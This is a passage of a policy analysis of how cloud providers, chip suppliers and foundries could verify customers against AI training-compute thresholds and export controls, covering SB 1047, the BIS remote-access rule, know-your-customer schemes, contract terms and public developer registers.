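In response to public feedback, the Department left out a requirement to collect national identification numbers. It also let providers that followed good security practices apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports. It estimated that the industry would spend about 127,000 hours explaining the rule to foreign resellers and processing reports from and about those resellers and foreign customers.

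The comment period on the 2024 proposal closed on 29 April. Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports, was revoked the following January. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a copy of the text collected in March 2025, still presents the rule as proposed. It is unclear whether the Department has formally withdrawn the proposal since then. The identity checks came from the separate 2021 order, so they could in principle go ahead without the training reports.

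### California's SB 1047

According to the California Legislature's digest of a late version of SB 1047, an operator of a computing cluster needed written policies for customers who used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model", and had to assess whether those customers intended to use the cluster to train one. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes these as know-your-customer requirements and adds that operators had to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model. The state's Attorney General could ask for records of what the operator had done.

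An operator could therefore decide which customers to question from how much capacity they used, and only then had to ask about their plans. That test is easier to follow than "could result in". The duty also applied to American customers.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined a computing cluster as linked machines that can train AI and have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A provider with only our 10,000 chips would have been exempt, but one with 60,000 linked H100s would have had to apply its policies to any customer whose share was enough to train a covered model.

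Whether our order was enough to train a covered model depends on how the bill defined one. A new model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model made by fine-tuning a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 2027, a state agency would have set the compute figures.

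At $39 million, our order could not have paid for a new covered model by itself, however efficiently the customer used the chips. The salesperson could be sure of this from the price, but not from the operation count alone. If the customer already had a covered model and wanted to fine-tune it, however, the order would cost enough to meet the price test, and the chips would reach 3 × 10^25 operations at 39% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The salesperson would then have needed to know what the customer had already trained, which was at least settled by the day of the sale.

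Under the price test, two customers could use the same number of operations, but only one would have a covered model. At 40% utilisation and $1.80 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $126 million with 16-bit numbers and about $63 million with 8-bit numbers. The definition also used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the operator would have had to predict the customer's estimate as well as its training plan.

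In practice, the salesperson would have known the customer's identity, order size and stated intentions. If the customer answered "inference", the operator could arguably have made its assessment by recording that answer. If the answer was false, the power to shut down the chips would have helped only if the operator found out in time.

SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped both the price test and the duty on cluster operators. The act contains no explanation for dropping the duty. One possible reason, inferred from the act's design, is that it relies on developers to publish information about themselves.

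### Later rules

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a set of export controls on advanced chips and models, again relied on the customer's stated intentions. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a cloud provider in certain cases "should inquire if the customer intends to export the model", and then apply for a licence or tell the customer that it might need one. The provider was asking where a model would go, not predicting how much compute its training would use. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

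Other recent American measures focus on who can use the chips. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote use of chips. A chip-export rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company that receives the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The remote-access rule of November 2026 bases its threshold on the computing capacity that certain foreign-owned companies can use, so a supplier can apply it without predicting a training run.

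## What changes when a rule counts capacity instead of training?

A regulator can avoid forecasts by basing a rule on something the parties already know on the day of the sale. The usual choice is capacity, meaning how many chips a customer can use and how fast they are. The order form gives the number of chips and the manufacturer publishes their speed, so the seller does not have to guess the utilisation, the number format or how the customer will use its 90 days. But a capacity rule also covers many customers who will never train a large model.

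The main example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This American export control took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites data from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggesting that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

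### Who needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers containing them, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country. The supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. These embargoed countries, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, are China, Russia, Iran and about twenty others.

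No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides each application case by case. Case-by-case review is more lenient than BIS's policy on selling chips directly to restricted companies, which is generally to presume refusal, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The test depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on the size of any model. A French laboratory with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has duties under the EU AI Act, but it can rent as many chips abroad as it likes without triggering section 744.24. A Chinese bank that uses 1,000 H100s in Germany to detect fraud would trigger it, even if the bank has never trained a model near a compute threshold.

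The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because section 744.24 restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in an American data centre have not been exported (National Law Review, 2026). The cloud provider can rent the 10,000 chips in our order to a company from Shanghai without a licence under this section if they are in Virginia, but would need one if they are in Germany. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

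BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of the chips' purpose or quantity, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports that include the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties. A seller can apply most of this test from the delivery address, but it still needs to know who owns the recipient.

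### How much computing 12 million TPP represents

TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware, since BIS had not:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
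|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Our order for 10,000 H100s comes to about 158 million TPP, or 13 times the limit. Four racks of B300s are already over it.

Dividing the limit by the bit length converts it to operations per second, which can be used to compare it with a compute threshold. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, chips with that capacity would take about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and more than ten years to perform 10^26, the American one. Using 8-bit numbers would halve those times. Even at the full 8-bit peak, which no real job sustains, the chips would take 77 days to reach the EU threshold and a little over two years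 to reach the American one.

A restricted company can therefore trigger the rule with far less computing capacity than a large training run needs. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a developer needs about 3,250 H100s (51 million TPP) to reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, and about 32,500 (515 million TPP) to reach 10^26. A regulator that wanted to use capacity to find 90-day training runs above the American threshold could set its limit more than 40 times higher than BIS did and still catch them at that utilisation.

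TPP measures speed, however, and the section's test has no minimum rental period. A restricted company that rented 758 H100s for one day would exceed the limit, even though at 40% utilisation it would perform only about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold. If it rented 757 for two years, it could train a model with about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, without exceeding the limit. The second plan is slow and probably commercially unattractive, but it shows that the rule can leave out a training run above the threshold as well as cover many below it.

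These mismatches are less serious because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mean the limit to stand in for 10^25 or 10^26. BIS describes its aim as keeping restricted companies from a level of computing power they could use for "training or running of advanced SI models". ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the term for AI that an executive order requires.) Its concerns include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which a company can pursue with a model somebody else has trained, so it makes sense to count inference, as a capacity limit does automatically. The summary of the rule puts more weight on training, though, and the case for such a low limit is weaker there. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, a 90-day rental just over the limit supplies about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. That is enough to train a useful model or do a substantial amount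 of fine-tuning, but it is less than a quarter of the EU threshold.

### Which chips to add together

The rule counts "linked data centers" together so that a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading its chips over several buildings. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. The links can be digital or physical. A cloud provider that gives a restricted customer 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Madrid would have to count 800, or 12.7 million TPP, if it runs the two sites as one pool.

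The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule does not clearly resolve whether the operator must add them up, and advises companies to document their method. Katten recommends tracking the computing power allocated to each customer group. The preamble, the official explanation printed before the rule, describes access provided to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. But the government is concerned with how much computing power reaches restricted countries, which is a reason to combine their totals. A cautious operator would do so until BIS says otherwise.

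The word "access" is also ambiguous, because cloud customers are often entitled to use more chips than they normally do. If a restricted customer may use up to 1,000 H100s but typically uses 200, the operator has to decide whether to count 15.8 million TPP or 3.2 million. "Access" suggests the larger figure, since the customer could use all 1,000 at any time. An operator that counted only average use could exceed the limit on the customer's busiest day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and how to add up capacity as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

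A restricted company could still split its purchases among unrelated sellers. It could rent 700 H100s from each of five providers, and each would supply about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit. The company would have 3,500 chips, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about 84 days at 40% utilisation if it could make them work together efficiently. If the company connected the five sites itself, they might count as linked data centres, but no provider would know that unless it learned about the other four, for example by pooling records.

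### What the chip seller still has to find out

The data centre that rents out the chips can see how much a restricted customer rents, but the company that sold it the chips cannot. Section 744.24 does not limit the size of a shipment, so a supplier can tell very little from its own orders about whether it needs a licence. On the section's plain wording, a supplier needs a licence to send eight chips to a data centre abroad if that data centre already gives a restricted company access to 758 H100s, but it needs no licence under this section to send 100,000 chips to one that serves only French and Japanese customers.

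The words "will provide" also mean that a supplier may still have to forecast at the time of sale. The operator of a new data centre may buy its chips before it has signed any customers. The supplier may then have to predict who will rent the chips and where those companies have their headquarters, although nobody has to predict a training run.

Under a note to the section, the supplier must obtain, and be able to show BIS, enough information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, that is a red flag "that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead.

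Under the remote-access rule, unlike the 2024 cloud proposal, the supplier is plainly expected to ask, and a missing answer counts against the supplier. A data centre can still give a plausible but false answer. That would not trigger the presumption, since the supplier would have received information. BIS would then have to show that the supplier knew the truth or should have inferred it from something else.

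A data centre may also need to know whom its customer works for. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble extends the requirement to a data centre that serves an unrestricted customer who trains, or helps train, models for a restricted company, or provides models to it. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents our 10,000 chips in Germany and trains a model under contract for a company in Beijing. The start-up's headquarters and ownership would raise no concern, and the order form would not mention Beijing. The data centre would have to ask what the start-up was doing and for whom to find the connection.

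Here the rule is less simple than counting capacity was supposed to make it. The operator does not need to estimate how many operations the start-up will use, but it does need to know whether the start-up is training a model for somebody else. "Providing" models could cover even more cases. A company that rents chips abroad to run a chatbot might have one restricted company among thousands of business users, and it is unclear how much of its capacity would then count towards the 12 million.

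### When the use changes after the sale

The rule restricts a supplier only if it has "knowledge" at the time of its own transaction, so a sale can be lawful even if the data centre later rents the chips to a restricted company. If an operator later starts giving restricted companies access above the limit, BIS treats that as a new transaction, a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This applies even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export.

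Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must state that using the chips to provide restricted companies with computing power above the limit requires a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it.

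This is a sensible division of work. The supplier checks what it can at the sale, and the operator takes over afterwards because it holds the contracts and can see who is using the chips. But the arrangement depends on foreign operators obeying an American rule. BIS can threaten to cut off future chips, and operators that want to expand will take that seriously, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to.

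Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the operator must have the licence, not just have applied for it, by 17 February 2027. The 90-day provision applies to a "significant volume of compute power" but does not define the phrase. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million limit, but adds that the provision does not specify which prohibition the licence would exempt the operator from.

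### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS made an exception for only one use. A supplier does not need a licence under section 744.24 if the data centre provides the computing power exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", meaning software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media site. The definition excludes systems that generate text, images, software or other new content. The supplier must send BIS a report covering the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier made.

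BIS says it excludes these systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Without the exclusion, a Chinese online shop that ranks products on 1,000 H100s in Germany would need a licence on the same terms as a Chinese AI laboratory using the same capacity. The exclusion fixes this overreach in the capacity test, but it depends on what the chips will be used for, which the seller cannot see. Training a chatbot on them for even one night would end the shop's "exclusive" use, but the order would look the same if the shop planned to do so.

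It is also unclear how long existing arrangements can rely on the exclusion. Katten found that the preamble conflicts with the exclusion because it gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days and then requires a licence. Katten recommends confirming that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

### The dispute over the older rule

Since 2023, Section 744.23 of the regulations has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says in the preamble to the remote-access rule that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the restricted company receives the chips. BIS reads it as also covering chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS says companies that broke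 the requirement should report themselves.

This test uses a share of capacity and section 744.24 uses an amount, so the two can give different results. A restricted company with 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has only 9.5 million TPP, which is within the older limit, but its 60% share is over the new one. If a restricted company rented our 10,000 chips in a data centre of 60,000, its share of about 17% would be within the new limit, but its 158 million TPP would be over the older one. The seller needs to know both the customer's allocation and the size of the data centre.

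Many companies had understood the 2023 rule differently. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that export rules did not cover cloud computing services, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier deployments as "contestable".

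BIS's statements support the critics. When it issued the "for an entity" rule in October 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China renting computing power and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response" (quoted in Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*, 2025). That would be a strange thing to write if the rules already prohibited such rentals. BIS could reply that the older control covers only the dominant user of a data centre, which left smaller rentals to consider. That is possible, but a company could not have inferred a 50% threshold from the phrase "for an entity".

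It is also unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for every part of the new rule, according to WilmerHale. The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported as a way to extend its authority, has not become law. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing physical export controls did not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since restricted companies already could not buy the chips themselves.

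That argument is strong as policy. If it is dangerous for a company to own 10,000 chips, it is hard to see why renting them across a border should be safe. But the argument does not explain why the company may rent them in Virginia, or settle whether BIS or Congress should have made the change.

The practical complaint is about the work of complying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms that let them see their customers' customers, and a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their whole customer base. Katten advises them to obtain statements about intended use, prohibit resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers. A large cloud company can probably spread this work over many contracts. A small data centre with 2,000 chips and no restricted customers would spend most of its effort proving that nothing needs a licence.

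### The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had used TPP differently, as an allowance for each buyer. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions. One exception let a recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is just under 1,700 H100s. The exception did not limit the number of shipments within that total.

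The allowance was more than twice the present limit of 12 million, but it counted chips delivered to a recipient over a year, while the present limit counts the computing power that restricted companies can use at a given time. The present limit also does not apply to data centres without such customers. Most buyers outside the restricted countries therefore face a looser rule now, despite the lower figure, although buyers in the five countries that BIS singled out may not.

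An annual allowance deals well with repeated small orders in the same year, because they all count towards one total, but it works less well over longer periods. A company that received 1,699 H100s every year would stay within the allowance and own 5,097 after three years. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 57 days.

It also raised the same problem of separate sellers. If three resellers each shipped 1,000 H100s to the same customer, each would be well within the allowance while the customer received 3,000. A reseller could check its own shipments but would need the customer's word or the other resellers' records for the rest.

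The rule also set limits above the level of the individual buyer. For many countries, BIS would presume approval of licences up to a national cap. Companies with a worldwide authorisation to build data centres had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS never enforced the rule, so it is unknown whether these limits would have worked.

### How a foundry checks a chip it did not design

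Foundries, which manufacture chips from other companies' designs, have a similar problem earlier in the supply chain. Another company often packages the chips, putting the finished silicon in a protective case with electrical connections. US export controls are stricter for chips designed or marketed for data centres, but a foundry may not know how fast the finished product will be or who will buy it. A designer could order an AI processor and describe it as something else.

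BIS addressed this in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. As Legal 500 explains, they could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- The designer had "approved" or "authorized" status.
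- A foundry packaged the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and verified its transistor count.
- An approved packaging company packaged it and verified the count.

Transistors are the switches that do a chip's arithmetic, and a data-centre processor needs a very large number of them. A chip with few enough transistors therefore cannot be as powerful as a data-centre processor, whatever its designer calls it. The packaging stage matters because a designer could have several small pieces of silicon made separately and then combined at that stage into one large processor. Counting the transistors on only one piece would underestimate the finished chip.

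So the foundry doesn't have to observe how the chip is eventually used. It relies on either the designer's trusted status or a physical property that someone can count. The transistor count works like the chip-hour minimum for cloud orders. A low count can rule out what the regulator is worried about, but a high count can't confirm it, because a chip with many transistors might be for a games console. The presumption treats doubtful cases as controlled.

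A regulator could write a similar presumption for compute thresholds, for example by requiring cloud providers to treat any order above 14 million H100-hours as a possible 10^26 training run unless the customer had a trusted status or could show otherwise. However, a packager can count the transistors on the chip in front of it, while a cloud provider would have nothing equivalent to count. The training run does not exist when the customer places the order, so the customer can offer only a plan.

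The remote-access rule narrowed the foundry exceptions in November 2026. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is in one of many listed countries, including China and the five countries with the new licence requirement. Such a designer generally needs approved or authorised status instead. National Law Review advises foundries to check the location of both the designer and its parent. BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for controlled data-centre chips whose designer has neither status.

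BIS describes the change as a way to oversee companies from certain countries that get their advanced chips made elsewhere. It gives the government more control but discards useful evidence, because a foundry may now have to treat a small chip as a data-centre chip even when an accurate count would show that it is not one. The change also affects companies well outside China. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, because companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and must already have "approved" status to avoid the new requirement.

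## What can a seller learn from the customer's identity, statements and public records?

A foundry that can't tell what a chip is for can rely on the designer's official status. Cloud customers have no such status, so the provider in our example has to do its own checks. It can find out who the customer is, ask what the chips are for, write the answers into the contract and search public records. How much it learns depends heavily on the customer. Suppose two customers each ask to rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days. One is an established laboratory that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The other is a new company with a billion dollars of investment and no products.

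### Who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers, find out who owns them and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a version for companies that rent out computing power. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of the directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it would also need dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would then check all this against government registries. Egan and Heim expect customers to have the information ready because their banks require it.

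The provider would also compare the names with government lists. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend several American ones:

- the Entity List, of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods
- the Treasury's sanctions lists
- the Denied Persons List, of people and companies that have lost their export privileges
- the Unverified List, of foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm
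- the Military End-User List.

Commercial software can search these lists and trace ownership automatically, but it will miss connections that are absent from its data.

The lists help the provider decide whether it may deal with the customer, but none of them records how much compute anyone has used for training. Both of our customers could pass every check, and the provider would still not know whether either was about to reach a threshold.

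The provider can learn somewhat more from the customer's ownership. The American revenue test adds up the revenues of a company and its affiliates, so a start-up without sales may exceed $500 million if a large group owns it. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk and, if necessary, make the customer explain it or lose access. They would also flag requests for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models, but our order is too small to be flagged this way.

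The provider learns almost nothing from these checks about the established laboratory beyond what it knew from the name. But it may learn who controls the new company and who is paying the $39 million, which is useful even though it does not reveal the training plan.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of enhanced KYC as "medium", meaning that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer could evade it. They say the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on tests. They were rating how reliably a check would catch a breach of export controls, for example by a state-linked buyer or a broker for one. This shouldn't be read as a rating of how well KYC verifies compute thresholds, because a check that is fairly good at exposing a hidden Chinese owner can still be useless for predicting how many operations a model will take.

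### What shell companies can hide

A shell company has little or no business of its own, and its owner may use it to keep another name off the paperwork. Its documents can still be genuine. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that an American rule on disclosing beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder to use shell companies this way, but they still expected some buyers to hide their identity. They suggested that government investigators do spot checks, which would be feasible while only a few companies were buying compute on this scale.

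Shell companies also make it easier to split a purchase. Our order comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, above the 14 million that an H100 customer would need to reach 10^26 operations at the 8-bit peak. If two shells order 5,000 chips each, each order comes to 10.8 million, which is below that amount. American banks have had the same problem. They must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers avoided this by spreading their money over several days and accounts until Congress made that a crime.

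Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for single customers posing as several, because such customers can get around the terms of service. A large training run needs fast connections between its chips. If two supposedly unrelated companies ask the same provider to put their chips on one network, the provider has a good reason to ask why. If the companies buy from different providers, neither provider will see such a request.

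### When the checks should begin

Thorough identity checks on every cloud customer would cost a lot. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They therefore proposed KYC only for customers above a compute threshold, and suggested starting at the amount used to develop models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models. At least 33 models had reached 10^25 operations by June 2025, so the scheme would have become much broader if nobody had raised the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews that could raise or lower it.

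Many contracts state the total amount of compute, so the provider knows at signing whether it must carry out the checks. Otherwise the provider counts chip-hours as the customer uses them. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold before completing the checks loses access.

They admit that it is hard to identify in advance which customers will cross the compute threshold. But they argue that the problem is smaller in practice because nobody rents thousands of scarce chips without talking to a sales team first. They also expected customers to fall into two groups, with most using far less than the threshold and a few using far more.

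Our order falls between these groups. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, it supplies 31% of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so it would not trigger the first warning. If the provider instead converts chip-hours at the 8-bit peak to be safe, the first warning comes on day 30, the second on day 47 and the deadline for the checks on day 59. Because the same customer activity can produce either result, a scheme of this kind would need to tell providers which rate to use.

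The chip-hour total also includes work that never becomes part of a model. Egan and Heim note that development involves repeated attempts, so a customer may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run takes. A customer with 10^26 operations on its account might have a model trained with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25 operations, or no new model if it was running a chatbot.

That drawback is acceptable because the rule only decides when the provider starts asking questions. The provider does not have to predict a training run, and an honest chatbot company loses some time on paperwork. Treating every customer above the threshold as a frontier model developer would be a mistake.

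### What the customer says it will do

Once the provider knows who the customer is, it can ask for a signed statement of what the chips are for. Avellar and Grunewald propose a declaration with the customer's line of business, its intended workloads, where it will run them and an acknowledgement of prohibited uses. "AI model training" would be an acceptable answer on such a form, but it is too vague for a compute threshold. A useful statement would have to include:

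- the size of the planned model, counting only the parameters it uses for each token
- the number of training tokens, including repeats
- the number format and expected utilisation
- the operations already used, if the customer is continuing to train an existing model
- any reinforcement learning or synthetic data planned for later
- the dates of the run and the other suppliers of compute.

The provider can at least check whether the customer's answers are consistent. If the new company describes the 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, training it would take about 79 days at 40% utilisation, which is plausible for a 90-day rental. If it instead describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, training would take about 25 hours at the same utilisation, and a salesperson should ask how the customer plans to use the other 89 days.

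The customer may have a good answer, such as a long series of experiments. A customer that wants to mislead the provider can do the arithmetic too and choose numbers that fit, or say that the chips are for inference.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers would struggle to verify these statements, since training and large-scale inference both need a great deal of computing. They suggest starting with the type of cluster and its networking, because customers generally specify both in the order. A request to connect all 10,000 chips in one fast network points towards training, while a request for twenty groups of 500 near large cities looks more like a service for the public. This is good evidence and doesn't intrude on the customer's privacy, but it isn't proof, because a customer may want one large network so that it can switch between training and inference.

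The provider can also compare the statement with the customer's business. Because customers can falsify records they supply themselves, Avellar and Grunewald would have an accredited auditor, preferably one who knows the country, do this from company registries, annual reports and financial statements. Their example of a warning sign is a biological research laboratory with unusually high compute use. They rate these line-of-business checks "low", meaning that the checks can flag a problem but a moderately resourced buyer acting alone could defeat them. Such a buyer could, for instance, set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order.

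Again, their judgement is about export controls, and the check is probably even weaker for compute thresholds, because an AI company doesn't need a front company to explain an order for AI chips. The established laboratory trains models and also runs them for the public, so its business fits an order for training or inference. The new company's business fits training, but it has no products, so if it claimed to need 10,000 chips for inference, it would have trouble telling the provider who its users are. A provider can expect to find little more than this kind of mismatch.

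A customer may give a poor answer without hiding a crime. The threshold laws mostly require developers to report and publish information, so a developer has less reason than a smuggler to lie about its plans. But a developer may well refuse to reveal the size of its next model to a cloud provider that also trains models. The provider could instead accept a range, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 operations", which would be enough to compare with the thresholds.

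### What a contract can add

A customer's statement describes its plan on the day of signing. The provider can cover later changes in the contract, mainly through three terms: a promise not to cross a threshold without notice, a duty to correct the statement when the plan changes, and a right to suspend service.

The promise has to cover all the compute used to train the model. Suppose the established laboratory has already trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and promises that "this rental" will not exceed 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the rental stays within that limit for all 90 days, but the model's total passes 10^26 after about a month. A better term would require notice before any model trained wholly or partly on the provider's chips passes the threshold, counting earlier training and compute from other suppliers.

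The duty to update need not add much work for a developer under the EU's rules, because the contract could require the developer to tell the provider on the day it notifies the European Commission. A company not subject to those rules would have to set up its own monitoring, and a small company might reasonably object.

A cloud provider's main advantage over a chip seller is the right to suspend service. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) notes that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage, whereas a seller loses control of its chips after export. But at $1.80 per chip-hour, suspending our customer would cost the provider about $430,000 a day in lost revenue. The provider would also need to know that the customer had broken the contract, and the customer is usually the one with that information.

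Contract terms therefore work best with honest customers whose plans change. The new company may sign in December for a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and decide in February to train for twice as long. Without a duty to update, nobody would tell the provider. If the company lied from the start, the contract gives the provider grounds to cut it off and perhaps claim damages, but only after something else exposes the lie.

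If the customer sublets the chips, its own promise not to train a large model is no evidence of what its tenants will do. Egan and Heim recommend that providers investigate such sublessors where relevant. A provider could also require its customer to put the same terms in each tenant's contract.

### Looking the customer up

A provider could look for a customer on an official list instead of predicting what the customer will do. A salesperson can search a list in a minute without calculating anything. As of December 2026, however, the lists are incomplete, and they record past facts about companies and models.

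New York comes closest to having a register of developers. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened a portal where companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. The state can take action against companies that don't, but a spokesperson would not say how.

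New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed a statement. The requirement takes effect on 1 January, so a seller cannot yet count on finding a list. A company's presence on the list will show that it considers itself a large frontier developer. The list need not show which models the company has trained or how much compute they took, because developers don't have to report either in their statements. They do have to report their names, addresses, contacts and owners, including anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer. These details would help a seller identify the customer if the office published them, but it only has to publish the list of developers.

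A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. An entry could therefore be almost two years old and still valid. That would matter little for the company's name, but a laboratory can train several new models in two years.

Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must ensure that a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list yet. The list could include a model still in training, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends, but a developer would probably argue that the existence of an unreleased model is a trade secret.

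The EU's other public records also have gaps. In August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Many of these companies' models may be well below 10^25 operations, but a supplier still can't assume a developer has published everything it should. The Commission also sent a separate set of questions about safety and has not named the companies that received them.

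California requires developers to publish their own documents, so a supplier has to search company by company. A large frontier developer's safety framework shows that the developer considers itself covered by the law and explains how it manages risks, but not what it will train next. Transparency reports come out only when a model is released, so they don't help with a planned model either. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical frameworks and reports, so a supplier that has found one state's documents would rarely learn anything new from the other's. Suppliers have no part in checking these disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, explains that California trusts developers to disclose their practices and relies on government bodies to verify the claims.

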